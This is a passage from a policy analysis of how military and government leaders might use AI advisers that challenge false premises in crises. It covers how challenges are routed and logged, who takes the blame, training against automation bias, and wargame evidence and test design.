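The officers make a poor adviser usable, but they waste more than half the value of a good one. The calculation also overstates how much they help, because it treats their judgements as independent. In 1973 and 2023, officers at several levels held the same premise, so if one of them found a warning absurd, the next probably would have too.

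Once an adviser has tested well, its challenges to orders that are hard to reverse should go to the leader and the staff at the same time. The staff should be able to attach a comment, such as "this sensor has been faulty since Tuesday", but not delay or delete the challenge. A copy should also go to someone who had no part in forming the premise. The drawback is that the intelligence chief loses some authority and may come to see the adviser as a rival.

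Suppression can also happen earlier, when someone raises the adviser's threshold for issuing a challenge or disconnects a data feed. The staff who own the premise should not be able to do this alone, and the leader's screen should show whether the adviser is running and what data it is receiving. The clearest sign of failure is that the adviser has issued challenges the leader hasn't seen. A subtler sign is that staff start logging premises too vague for anything to contradict.

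### Who has to answer

Gerber proposes requiring commanders to hear a red team's findings and planners to record why they set them aside. She models this on a rule American intelligence agencies adopted in 2015, which requires analysts to identify their core assumptions and explain why they rejected credible alternatives. Such a duty would have forced Central Command's planners to address the doubts they already shared.

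The case against a duty to reply is that it takes time and may produce only paperwork. Hospital doctors who had to give reasons for overriding alerts often picked the most convenient one, and staff who resent the adviser could do the same. According to a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, quoted by Gerber, organisations often use red teaming "for optics".

The duty to reply should require less when time is short. A page of reasons is appropriate for a war plan, but one spoken sentence is enough for a strike twelve minutes away, and a duty officer can write it down. If the officer who formed the premise answers every challenge to it, the reply will usually be a defence. A deputy or another branch should therefore write the reply, and the leader should approve it. If months of replies never lead to a changed order or even an extra check, the duty has become a formality.

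### What goes in the log

In 2023, the warnings about Gaza were scattered across emails, sentries' reports and briefings. According to Israel National News, a later investigation found that putting them on a single map might have led to a different conclusion. An official quoted in JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct 7* says that reports were "streaming in separately" and nobody said that they added up to something different. A log of each premise, challenge and reply would let someone consider the warnings together, provided that person is responsible for doing so.

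The main argument against a full log is that people speak less freely when they expect an inquiry to read their words. A prime minister who is unsure may hesitate to ask "could this be an accident?" if the question will appear in a newspaper. A detailed list of a government's doubts would also be valuable to an enemy.

A short log reduces both risks. It should record the premise, the challenge, when the leader saw it, the reply and the order that followed, but it doesn't need a transcript. Nobody in the headquarters should be able to alter past entries, and an outside office should hold a copy. The log is failing if people start making important decisions in unrecorded phone calls, or if staff log a premise after they know the outcome.

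### Who takes the blame

The Agranat Commission recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's deputy for research. It did not hold Dayan directly responsible, because it reasoned that a defence minister was not obliged to order more precautions than his generals and intelligence chief recommended. Many Israelis saw Elazar as a scapegoat, as JTA reported in its headline, *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report Many See Elazar as Scapegoat*.

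Under the standard that protected Dayan, if an AI adviser counts as official advice, a leader can keep his career safe only by obeying it. Fear of blame can therefore produce automation bias even in a leader who understands the machine perfectly well. Suppose a commander expects an inquiry to treat a mistaken strike twice as harshly if he overrode a challenge to order it. He will then count the loss as 20 units instead of 10 and pause whenever his doubt exceeds 4 ÷ 24, or about 17 per cent. A challenge from the weaker adviser, which justifies only 24 per cent doubt, would now stop him, although the country would be better off if he carried on.

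Letting leaders override the adviser without consequence has the opposite fault, because they could then simply ignore it. The best alternative is to judge the decision by what the leader knew and did at the time, including whether she spent the minutes she had on checking.

Judging the process can also become a way to excuse everybody. The Israeli intelligence directorate's own investigation of 7 October found no negligence or dereliction of duty by any of its personnel. *Examining the failures of Israel's intelligence on October 7*, a critical piece in Ynetnews, attacks that conclusion. Judging the process works only if an outside body does it and someone answers for each part of the process. Someone must also answer for the AI adviser, because a machine can't take responsibility for its errors. The headquarters should name the person who accepted the adviser's test results and the person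 who set its threshold.

Staff who pass on a challenge need protection whether or not it proves right, given that one officer received a reprimand in 1973 and a sentry was threatened with court-martial in 2023. Punishing missed warnings also does harm. The head of French military intelligence left his post within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, and French media linked his departure to the failure to foresee it. His successors might reasonably decide to warn of everything. If officers start forwarding every challenge without comment, or leaders start accepting right and wrong challenges alike after a scandal, they are probably protecting themselves instead of weighing the evidence.

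## Training leaders and staffs to weigh machine advice

Rules can put a challenge in front of a leader and oblige someone to answer it, but they can't ensure a good answer. Training might help, but official guidance on it concentrates on resisting a machine that is wrong, while a leader with a false premise needs the opposite skill of accepting a machine's answer when it is right. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that, as Kahn and colleagues note, urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* also warns of "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders accept a machine's answer without checking it.

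### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed their own country's planes or an adversary's. Participants checked features such as the wings and tail against a guide. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned at once whether each answer was right. They then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and with some features partly or fully hidden.

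After most answers, a "team member" offered its own identification, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its identification was right. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

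Participants switched 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, which fits Kovach and colleagues' finding that people make little use of accuracy figures.

Switching also varied with how much people knew about AI. The predicted rate after an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make staff more inclined to follow the machine, but the experiment didn't test training. It compared people whose knowledge and experience already differed.

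### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants, all aged 25 or under, who had been to university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

The cadets switched to wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. But the two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't seem to make them more likely to follow good advice. If they are right, a course that teaches officers to doubt machines could reduce automation bias without making officers any less likely to dismiss a correct challenge.

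That conclusion is less secure because all four percentages are shares of every AI-advised trial in the easier rounds (516 for the cadets and 1,592 for the civilians), whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also counted as following advice only if they switched answers, so a cadet who was already right and kept his answer when the AI agreed seems to count as having rejected correct advice.

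| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched to wrong advice, share of all trials** | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| **Switched to wrong advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted)** | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| **Did not switch to correct advice, share of all trials** | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| **Did not switch to correct advice, share of trials with correct advice (estimate)** | About 89% | About 90% |
| **First answers that were right in practice rounds** | 77% | 52% |
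| **Wrong first answers put right after correct advice (estimate)** | About half | About a fifth |

The estimates assume that the AI was right in half of the trials, as random assignment should roughly ensure. The last row also assumes that people's first answers were as accurate under time pressure as in practice, which probably overstates their accuracy. Even so, the cadets may well have been better than the civilians at using correct advice, as well as at resisting wrong advice. Counting only the trials in which the person and the AI disagreed would settle this.

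Kahn and colleagues' experiment did not test any training, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as good news about training. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have differed from the civilians before they arrived. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for knowledge of AI, trust in it, practice scores, age and sex. However, knowledge of AI made no significant difference in that analysis, so lessons about AI may not explain why the cadets did better. The researchers say they can't definitively prove that training was the cause.

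The cadets' response to testing is encouraging for an adviser with a tested record. They switched nearly twice as often when the team member had undergone extensive testing, and cared little whether it was a human or an AI. The matched civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Telling a prime minister that "11 out of 20 challenges like this one were right" will help only if the prime minister gives weight to testing, as the cadets did.

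This task is very different from a disputed crisis, though. The cadets had held their view for a few seconds, had given no orders and could see the answer in the picture. The prime minister has told her allies that her country is under attack, and she can't check that by looking at a picture.

### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

An experiment with serving personnel suggests that courses aimed only at over-trust may be addressing the wrong problem. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in which participants decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than an AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias. The full study, *Black Box Warfare*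 (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system and 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

This reluctance was not necessarily a mistake, because willingness to approve a strike doesn't show whether the strike was justified. The AI was also supplying the case for an attack, whereas an adviser that challenges a premise will often give a reason to hold fire. Soldiers who worry about civilian deaths might welcome that from a machine, but nobody seems to have tested this.

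More detailed information removed the gap between the human and the AI source, so a headquarters might overcome some distrust by showing the evidence instead of running a course. But the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, which put people through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, warns that they may not consider an AI tool's data at all.

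### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies were teaching analysts to test their premises long before they had AI advisers. The best-known method is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief. The analyst lists the rival explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks how well each item fits each explanation, and discards items that fit them all equally well. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour. Finally, the analyst checks how far the choice depends on a few items and lists future observations that would change it.

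A simple matrix for the blackout might look like this, with one point for each "inconsistent" and two for each "highly inconsistent":

| Evidence | The neighbour attacked | Equipment failed |
|---|---|---|
| **The whole north has lost power** | Consistent | Consistent |
| **A second substation has failed** | Consistent | Consistent |
| **The logs show no intrusion** | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| **A transformer began overheating 40 minutes before the outage** | Highly inconsistent | Consistent |
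| **Points against** | 3 | 0 |

The matrix is good at exposing weak evidence. Staff who have spent an hour collecting reports of failed substations can see that the reports fit both explanations. The score is less reliable, because ACH gives no guidance on how to include what the analyst knew beforehand. If the items are independent, the likelihoods estimated earlier for this case imply that the evidence should raise the air force commander's doubt about the attack from 15 to 55 per cent. If the neighbour had already attacked the grid twice that week, the commander might have had good reason to start with only 2 per cent doubt. The same evidence should then raise it to about 12 per cent, but the matrix would still favour equipment failure by 3 points to 0.

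It can also make weak evidence look decisive. Without the transformer evidence, equipment failure would lead in the matrix by 1 point to 0, even though the remaining items should leave the commander's doubt at about 15 per cent.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method (ACH) on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training. All 50 then judged which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to, using each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as the language he spoke. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a 46 per cent chance of being his.

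| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the likeliest tribe** | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| **Considered how well the evidence separated the tribes** | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| **Used the tribes' shares of the population** | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| **Reached a conclusion that matched their own working** | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made analysts pay more attention to which evidence mattered, but less to what they knew at the start, and they were no more accurate overall. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation. The trial may therefore have tested half-learned ACH rather than the method itself, but a busy staff may also get only half a day of training.

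The same analysts also gave probabilities for each tribe. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that ACH did not make these more accurate. The average error did fall by 61 per cent when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 and then combined several analysts' figures. A headquarters could copy this by having three officers write down their probabilities separately, though it would help less if all three had been watching the same faulty feed.

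Other trials give ACH little more support. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* found no advantage for ACH among 227 people. It also summarises an experiment by Martha Whitesmith, who used a scenario based on the Iraqi weapons intelligence to test the version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts. That version did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Her experiment was too small to detect moderate effects reliably, so ACH may help a little.

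Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them ask 6 of 24 questions. Whether or not they used ACH, students chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, so there was little bias for the method to remove.

The trial most relevant to a leader with a false premise is one of the smallest. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* found that people's existing beliefs strongly affected how they judged new evidence. Dhami and colleagues describe a later publication of this work, with 24 participants. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced the bias only among people without experience of analysis, and it didn't seem to make anyone more willing to switch hypotheses.

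Staff could still learn from ACH to name a rival explanation and look for evidence that separates it from the premise, without relying on the score. For the leader, Dhami and colleagues suggest a quicker alternative, "consider the opposite". In one experiment, people became less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence when they imagined how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way. The prime minister could ask herself whether she would have taken signs of an intrusion in the logs as evidence of an attack. If so, the absence of those signs has to count at least slightly against an attack.

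### Overconfidence and calibration training

Overconfidence makes leaders reject challenges they ought to accept, and it can be severe. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports surveys in which 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners estimated the probability that statements about world affairs were true. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true 57 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

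The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement was in front of them. Half of them might estimate the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. Someone who asks the staff only "How likely is it that this was an attack?" may therefore get too high a figure. Asking half of them "How likely is it that this was an accident?" instead would reveal the problem.

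Calibration training is the usual remedy for overconfidence. People give probabilities for a series of statements, find out which were true, and try again. Jeffrey Friedman, who ran the surveys, had only one session with each official, so he tested something shorter. A randomly chosen group first spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier officials had been. He measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The officials who read the briefing averaged 0.274, which is slightly better than the others' 0.291 because lower scores are more accurate.

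That is a good result for two minutes, but someone who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have scored 0.250. About 91 per cent of the improvement came from greater caution, which makes a leader easier to persuade but doesn't help her tell a correct challenge from a wrong one.

Correcting for overconfidence can also go too far. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to put its chance closer to 60 per cent than 90. If the air force commander followed this advice and lowered his confidence in an attack from 85 to 60 per cent, he would have 40 per cent doubt before any challenge arrived. That is already above the 29 per cent at which he should pause, so he would pause every time. His own record on logged premises would be a better guide than survey questions to how much he needs to correct himself.

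Nobody knows how long the effect of the two-minute briefing lasts. Dhami and colleagues cite a longer form of training, a video game with personal feedback, that reduced confirmation bias for at least two months.

### A training sequence

No study has tested a complete course in weighing an AI's challenges. The sequence below draws on the parts that researchers have tested and on inferences from other findings.

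| Stage | What trainees practise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Judging alone** | Giving probabilities for premises and learning the truth at once | Tested on general questions, but not on premises in a crisis |
| **2. The adviser is right and the trainee wrong** | Giving up a premise after acting on it | Inferred |
| **3. The adviser is wrong** | Checking a plausible challenge and rejecting it | Inferred from studies of how people monitor automation |
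| **4. Both kinds, against the clock** | Telling them apart in the time available | Inferred |

The first stage shows trainees how often they are wrong when they feel sure. Real crises seldom teach them this because the truth emerges so late. The results also give trainers a baseline. The cases should test premises like those the headquarters relies on, such as that a radar track is hostile or that a cable was cut deliberately.

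In the second stage, trainees should commit to a course of action before the challenge arrives. A trainee might call up reserves, brief an "ally" by telephone and order a strike, then learn about the transformer. Without orders to reverse, the exercise would be no harder than identifying aircraft. The feedback afterwards should point to the fact that settled the case, because a trainee who hears only that the adviser was right will learn to trust it more without learning to judge it better. Experience of this kind may help. Clinicians who had recently evaluated another TREWS alert dismissed fewer correct alerts, but that experience was not randomly assigned, so it may not explain the difference.

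Trainers have a reason to show the adviser's successes before its failures. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more distrustful of a system after it failed, even if it was normally very reliable. If the adviser's first challenge turns out to be nonsense, a trainee might dismiss the next ten.

The failures have to follow soon, however. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people followed more bad advice from automation that was consistently very accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. The wrong challenges should be as well written as the correct ones, so that trainees have to check the facts rather than judge by style. This stage should also include false premises that the adviser does not dispute. A course can then test what people do when the machine raises no challenge, which the aircraft experiments couldn't do.

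The last stage should match the adviser's real rates, including how often it misses a false premise. The second and third stages contain far more challenges than a real watch would, so trainers should tell trainees that the mix is artificial. Time pressure comes last because hurried people may settle for their first answer, and trainees who start under pressure might never learn to do anything else.

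A prime minister is unlikely to attend the full course, which is better suited to the duty officers and deputies who will see the challenges alongside her. She could take the two-minute briefing and work through two or three of the second-stage cases, in which she is sure of her view but the adviser is right. Staff will also need reminders once the system is in use, like the coaching that clinics in Kenya gave their clinicians.

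### Signs of bad training

Training can lead officers to accept more or fewer of the machine's challenges without improving their judgement of which are correct. Suppose trainers give an officer 20 correct and 20 wrong challenges before the course and a similar set afterwards. The table uses the commander's losses of 10 units for acting on a false premise and 4 for pausing on a true one.

| | Correct challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | Right responses out of 40 | Loss |
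|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the course** | 12 | 10 | 22 | 120 |
| **After, with uniform suspicion** | 6 | 4 | 22 | 156 |
| **After, with uniform deference** | 18 | 16 | 22 | 84 |
| **After, with better judgement** | 16 | 6 | 30 | 64 |

Uniform suspicion teaches the officer to reject challenges whether they are right or wrong, and he would do more damage in a crisis than before. A report that covered only automation bias would still count this as a success, because he now accepts 4 wrong challenges instead of 10. Uniform deference looks better than no training only because this example assigns a smaller loss to a needless pause than to a needless strike. If both were assigned a loss of 10 units, the first three rows would each total 180.

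Calibration scores can mislead. An officer who answers "50 per cent" to every premise may get a better Brier score than his overconfident colleagues, but he gives his commander nothing to act on. Trainers should also check that officers give higher probabilities to premises that turn out to be true than to those that turn out to be false.

Officers may also have learned the cases instead of the skill. If an overheated transformer always means an accident in the course, they will accept any challenge that mentions one, even when an enemy has fed the adviser false readings. Trainers should hold some cases back, vary which facts are decisive, and test the officers again under time pressure after two months.

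## Testing the arrangement in wargames

A wargame can show how an AI adviser and staff will work together in a crisis, which testing the adviser on past cases and training staff on invented ones doesn't. Armed forces have used AI in many wargames since 2023, but mostly to write plans faster, referee the game or play the enemy. None of the published games described here planted a false premise and then had an AI dispute it. The closest cases are two exercises at the US Army's staff college in which an AI happened to contradict something the players had assumed.

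Wargames don't show how people respond to an AI's advice when the AI is a player rather than an adviser. Language models lead countries or stand in for human teams in games such as Payne's and the one run by Lamparth and colleagues. In the November 2025 game described in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), AI played the adversary against NATO defence attachés.

### Two accidental challenges

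Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which a language model refereed by working out the result of each move. In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model's result left the battalion with 75 per cent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 per cent. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's result included full support from aircraft and artillery, which the scenario made available. The staff had assumed, without noticing, that this support would achieve little.

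They then reran the turn with weaker support. The battalion kept 65 per cent of its strength with weak artillery, 70 per cent with weak air support and 55 per cent when both were weak. The same model produced all four results, so the reruns show only that its answers depended on its inputs, though the article treats them as proof that its logic was sound. The model had also favoured friendly forces earlier in the exercise, when the staff gave it very detailed prompts.

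The disagreement was still useful because it exposed an assumption nobody had written down. But the staff had to ask for the explanation themselves, and they had neither a crisis deadline nor real orders to reverse.

In the second case, on 12 November 2025, two groups of 16 officers at the same college fought a simulated campaign in the Indo-Pacific. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, the AI found in the sixth turn that a staging base was running critically short of fuel, which the supply planners had not noticed. The article doesn't report how quickly they accepted this or what they changed. Officers repeatedly overruled the AI, for example when it underestimated enemy missiles.

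Participants in the exercises wrote both articles, which show that a model can expose a mistaken assumption. Neither reports how often the AI raised a false alarm or how often decision-makers accepted its challenges.

### What players did with machine advice

The most detailed record of players' behaviour comes from a game that didn't involve officers. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed 26 video-game players who each commanded a small naval battle six times. Players divided five aircraft between defending their carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend and another how many to send to attack, each basing its advice on its own part of the map. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players had 30 seconds to decide while the battle continued.

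The defensive adviser tended to recommend sending aircraft immediately and together, but players scored better when they waited and sent them gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late and left their defence unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the decision because the score came only at the end and reflected many choices involving both advisers.

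Players also became more cautious after heavy defeats than after big wins. Smaller wins and losses produced no clear difference.

The evidence that players misplaced the blame is indirect, because Parakh and Feigh inferred it from the players' moves and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players described the advisers' mistakes. Their standard for a correct response came partly from games the AI had played without people, so it assumed situations that some players never faced. The "best" strategy was the one that scored highest in these games. Half of the players saw each adviser's confidence in its recommendation, but the analysis pooled them with the rest, so it doesn't show whether seeing it helped.

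The result still matters for a headquarters that uses one AI to draft options and another to challenge premises. A leader who strikes on a false premise might distrust the challenger for interrupting, even though the fault lay in a sensor feed that both systems used. Reviewers should therefore trace the mistake to its source after a wargame, before anyone changes how much they rely on either system.

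Two exercises at the US Army War College give less systematic evidence about officers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025 in which a team used Donovan, a system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it. When they allowed it, the team immediately asked for a plan and received one that looked sound but ignored resource limits. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan could not work, yet one member replied, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

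In the other exercise, on 1 July 2025, student strategists proposed an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they didn't simply copy it. But no student proposal dealt with Taiwan, and the AI never pointed out the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that such models can't reason about possibilities missing from their data. They describe their evidence as anecdotal, and one exercise with GPT-4o can't establish this claim for newer models. The exercise does show why a test has to include cases in which the adviser misses the problem.

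At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, some students had access to a language model in four planning exercises during 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports, from the supplier's usage records and student surveys, that students used it most early on, while analysing the mission. They consulted it less when working in their own specialties, and small groups often settled questions among themselves instead of asking it. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an earlier trial at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, which also recorded what students asked their model but not whether its answers improved their plans.

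If leaders behave like these students, an adviser that waits for questions will help least in the situations where its advice is most important, because a confident leader surrounded by experienced staff has little reason to ask it anything. A wargame should therefore test challenges that the adviser raises without being asked.

### Faster plans

The US Air Force has run the largest series of these experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second experiment, held in July and August 2025, seven software teams watched battle managers choose weapons for targets without AI, then built tools to help them. The final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools. The third experiment, held in September 2025, covered planning a sequence of actions and included British and Canadian operators. The table combines figures from The War Zone's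 *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Second experiment: time to produce plans** | About 16 minutes | About 8 seconds |
| **Second experiment: number of plans** | 3 | 10 |
| **Third experiment: time to produce plans** | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| **Third experiment: share of plans that were workable** | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

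The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more dramatic figure for the second experiment, 30 times as many options as people alone, and reports that the tools were about as accurate as people. A Space Force general told The War Zone that many of the plans weren't fully workable. For example, a tool might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

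These figures measure how good and how fast the tools were, but not how often operators accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one, which is what a headquarters needs to know about challenges. The tasks also began after someone had identified the target, so an operator could choose the right weapon for a fighter when the target was actually an airliner.

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The first identified and categorised objects, the second matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and the third produced plans. A mistake by the first tool therefore becomes a premise for the other two. A useful further experiment would deliberately mislabel one object and record whether anyone noticed. The series may be moving towards such problems, since the programme's director promises future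 experiments with ambiguous problems and no perfect answer in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

In the staff-college exercise of 12 November, the two groups with AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed at most two. The organisers say that groups with AI also found 40 per cent more risks and possible developments. They don't say whether they assigned officers to the groups at random, so some of the difference may have come from the officers or the extra preparation.

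On 28 November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre used a game called *Frontlines of Rasputitsa* to test whether AI can help run a wargame. In the first phase, AI played alone and told a coherent story but broke the procedures. In the second, people played with AI help, and the AI explained the rules better than it carried them out. In the third, the organisers gave it the rules in a more structured form, and it followed them much better. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) gives no figures on whether players accepted the AI's advice.

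### What participants said about trust

Participants often liked these systems. A lieutenant in the third Air Force experiment was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools, whose plans she called "about 80% solutions". A captain in the May 2026 experiment said that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. Such comments help developers see what users like, but they are no better than trust ratings as evidence of good judgement.

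In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied stated trust more systematically. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, many of them in line to become senior leaders. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army used a new AI technology and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. He randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the AI's precision, its independence from human control, who regulated it and the number of civilian deaths.

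On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust in AI was 0.59 when its precision was moderate, 0.62 when it was substantial and 0.70 when it was maximum. Trust was also higher for intelligence collection (0.68) and protection (0.66) than for strikes. Officers trusted AI more when it was under international regulation and less when it was fully autonomous.

Because the descriptions varied at random, the results are good evidence about which ones raise officers' stated trust. But the officers received no advice from an AI and made no decision, so the results don't show how they would respond to a challenge. Some descriptions also included the outcome, such as how many civilians had died, which a leader can't know when the challenge arrives. The officers' interest in precision fits the West Point cadets' greater willingness to follow a tested adviser, so it makes sense to try telling players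 in a game how the adviser performed in tests.

### Why the CSIS deterrence games don't answer the question

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two crisis games in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led "Green State", which had promised to defend "Orange State" against a nuclear-armed rival, "Purple State". Purple's moves followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a crisis to missile strikes on an airfield and a naval base, and then to strikes on radars, satellites and bomber bases.

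The organisers randomly assigned players to two groups whose briefings differed only in the estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. Only one group knew what those capabilities were. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no significant difference in how the groups responded to the initial crisis. More than 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure.

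The players had no AI adviser, so the games tested whether knowing about an enemy's AI changes strategy, not whether a leader accepts advice from her own. Even on the first question, the evidence is limited. With about 15 players in each group, a comparison of how many chose a particular response would reliably detect only a difference of at least around 50 percentage points. Players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so their choices weren't fully independent.

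The design is still worth copying. With random assignment, identical briefings and a scripted enemy, a researcher could attribute a difference between teams to one feature of the adviser.

### A test with false premises and wrong challenges

A proper test could use the blackout scenario. Each team would have four players, acting as prime minister, intelligence chief, military commander and duty officer. Early reports would make an attack look likely, and the team would call up reserves, brief an ally and prepare the strike on the radars. A staff member would log the team's premise, and each player would privately write down the probability of an attack.

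The software would randomly assign the team to one of four kinds of run only at this point, so that what happens next can't affect the starting beliefs. Teams that had already begun to doubt the attack would need separate analysis, because accepting a challenge is easier for them.

| | Adviser challenges the premise | Adviser sends no challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Equipment failure caused the blackout** | Does the team check and cancel the strike? | Does the team find the mistake without help? |
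| **The neighbour caused the blackout** | Does the team check and keep to its premise? | Does the team become too sure because no challenge came? |

As in the training course, the correct and wrong challenges should be equally well written. In one version, the duty engineer would confirm that the transformer broke down. In the other, the engineer would report that the temperature readings were false and that someone had tampered with the controls. Only a team that calls the engineer can tell which version it is in.

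For a first test, the organisers should write the challenges in advance. A live model might give one team a clear warning and another a vague one, and the organisers couldn't tell whether the teams or the messages caused any difference in results. Once a message has worked, a second set of games can use the live adviser with its real delays and errors.

Each comparison should change only one feature. For example, half the teams might receive the message with a sentence that names a check and a deadline for making it, while the other half receive the message without that sentence. Later games could change who receives the message, whether the leader has to reply, or whether the staff has completed the training course. If the organisers changed all of these together, they would learn whether the package worked but not which parts to keep.

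The record should cover three things:

- **Belief.** Each player privately updates the probability of an attack after the challenge and again after any check.
- **Action.** The software records whether the team cancels, delays or carries out the strike, and whether it telephones the engineer.
- **Time to change.** The clock starts when the challenge appears on the leader's screen and stops at the first changed order.

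A challenge can raise a decision-maker's doubt without changing what she does. Suppose the prime minister's doubt rises from 10 to 40 per cent, but she lets the strike proceed. By the figures used earlier, 40 per cent doubt justifies a pause, so the challenge persuaded her enough and something else stopped her from acting on it. She may have found it too embarrassing to call the ally back, which better wording wouldn't solve. If her doubt had stayed at 10 per cent, the message would need improving. The Australian Army Research Centre's simulations measured action directly, by recording what people did in shoot-or-don't-shoot decisions instead of asking what they would do.

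An analysis of how quickly teams cancel an unjustified strike should include the teams that never do, recorded as not having cancelled by the end of the game. Suppose that with one message, four teams out of ten cancel, after an average of two minutes, and with another, eight out of ten cancel, after an average of four minutes. The first message looks faster if the analysis leaves out the teams that never cancelled, but the second stopped twice as many unjustified strikes.

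The organisers should also decide beforehand what counts as accepting a challenge. Otherwise, an observer who hopes the new message will work may count a leader's "let's keep that in mind" as a success.

### Why a few games cannot settle it

Suppose leaders accept 55 per cent of correct challenges with the ordinary message, and a new message would raise this to 70 per cent. By convention, a test should have no more than a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and at least an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one. These requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

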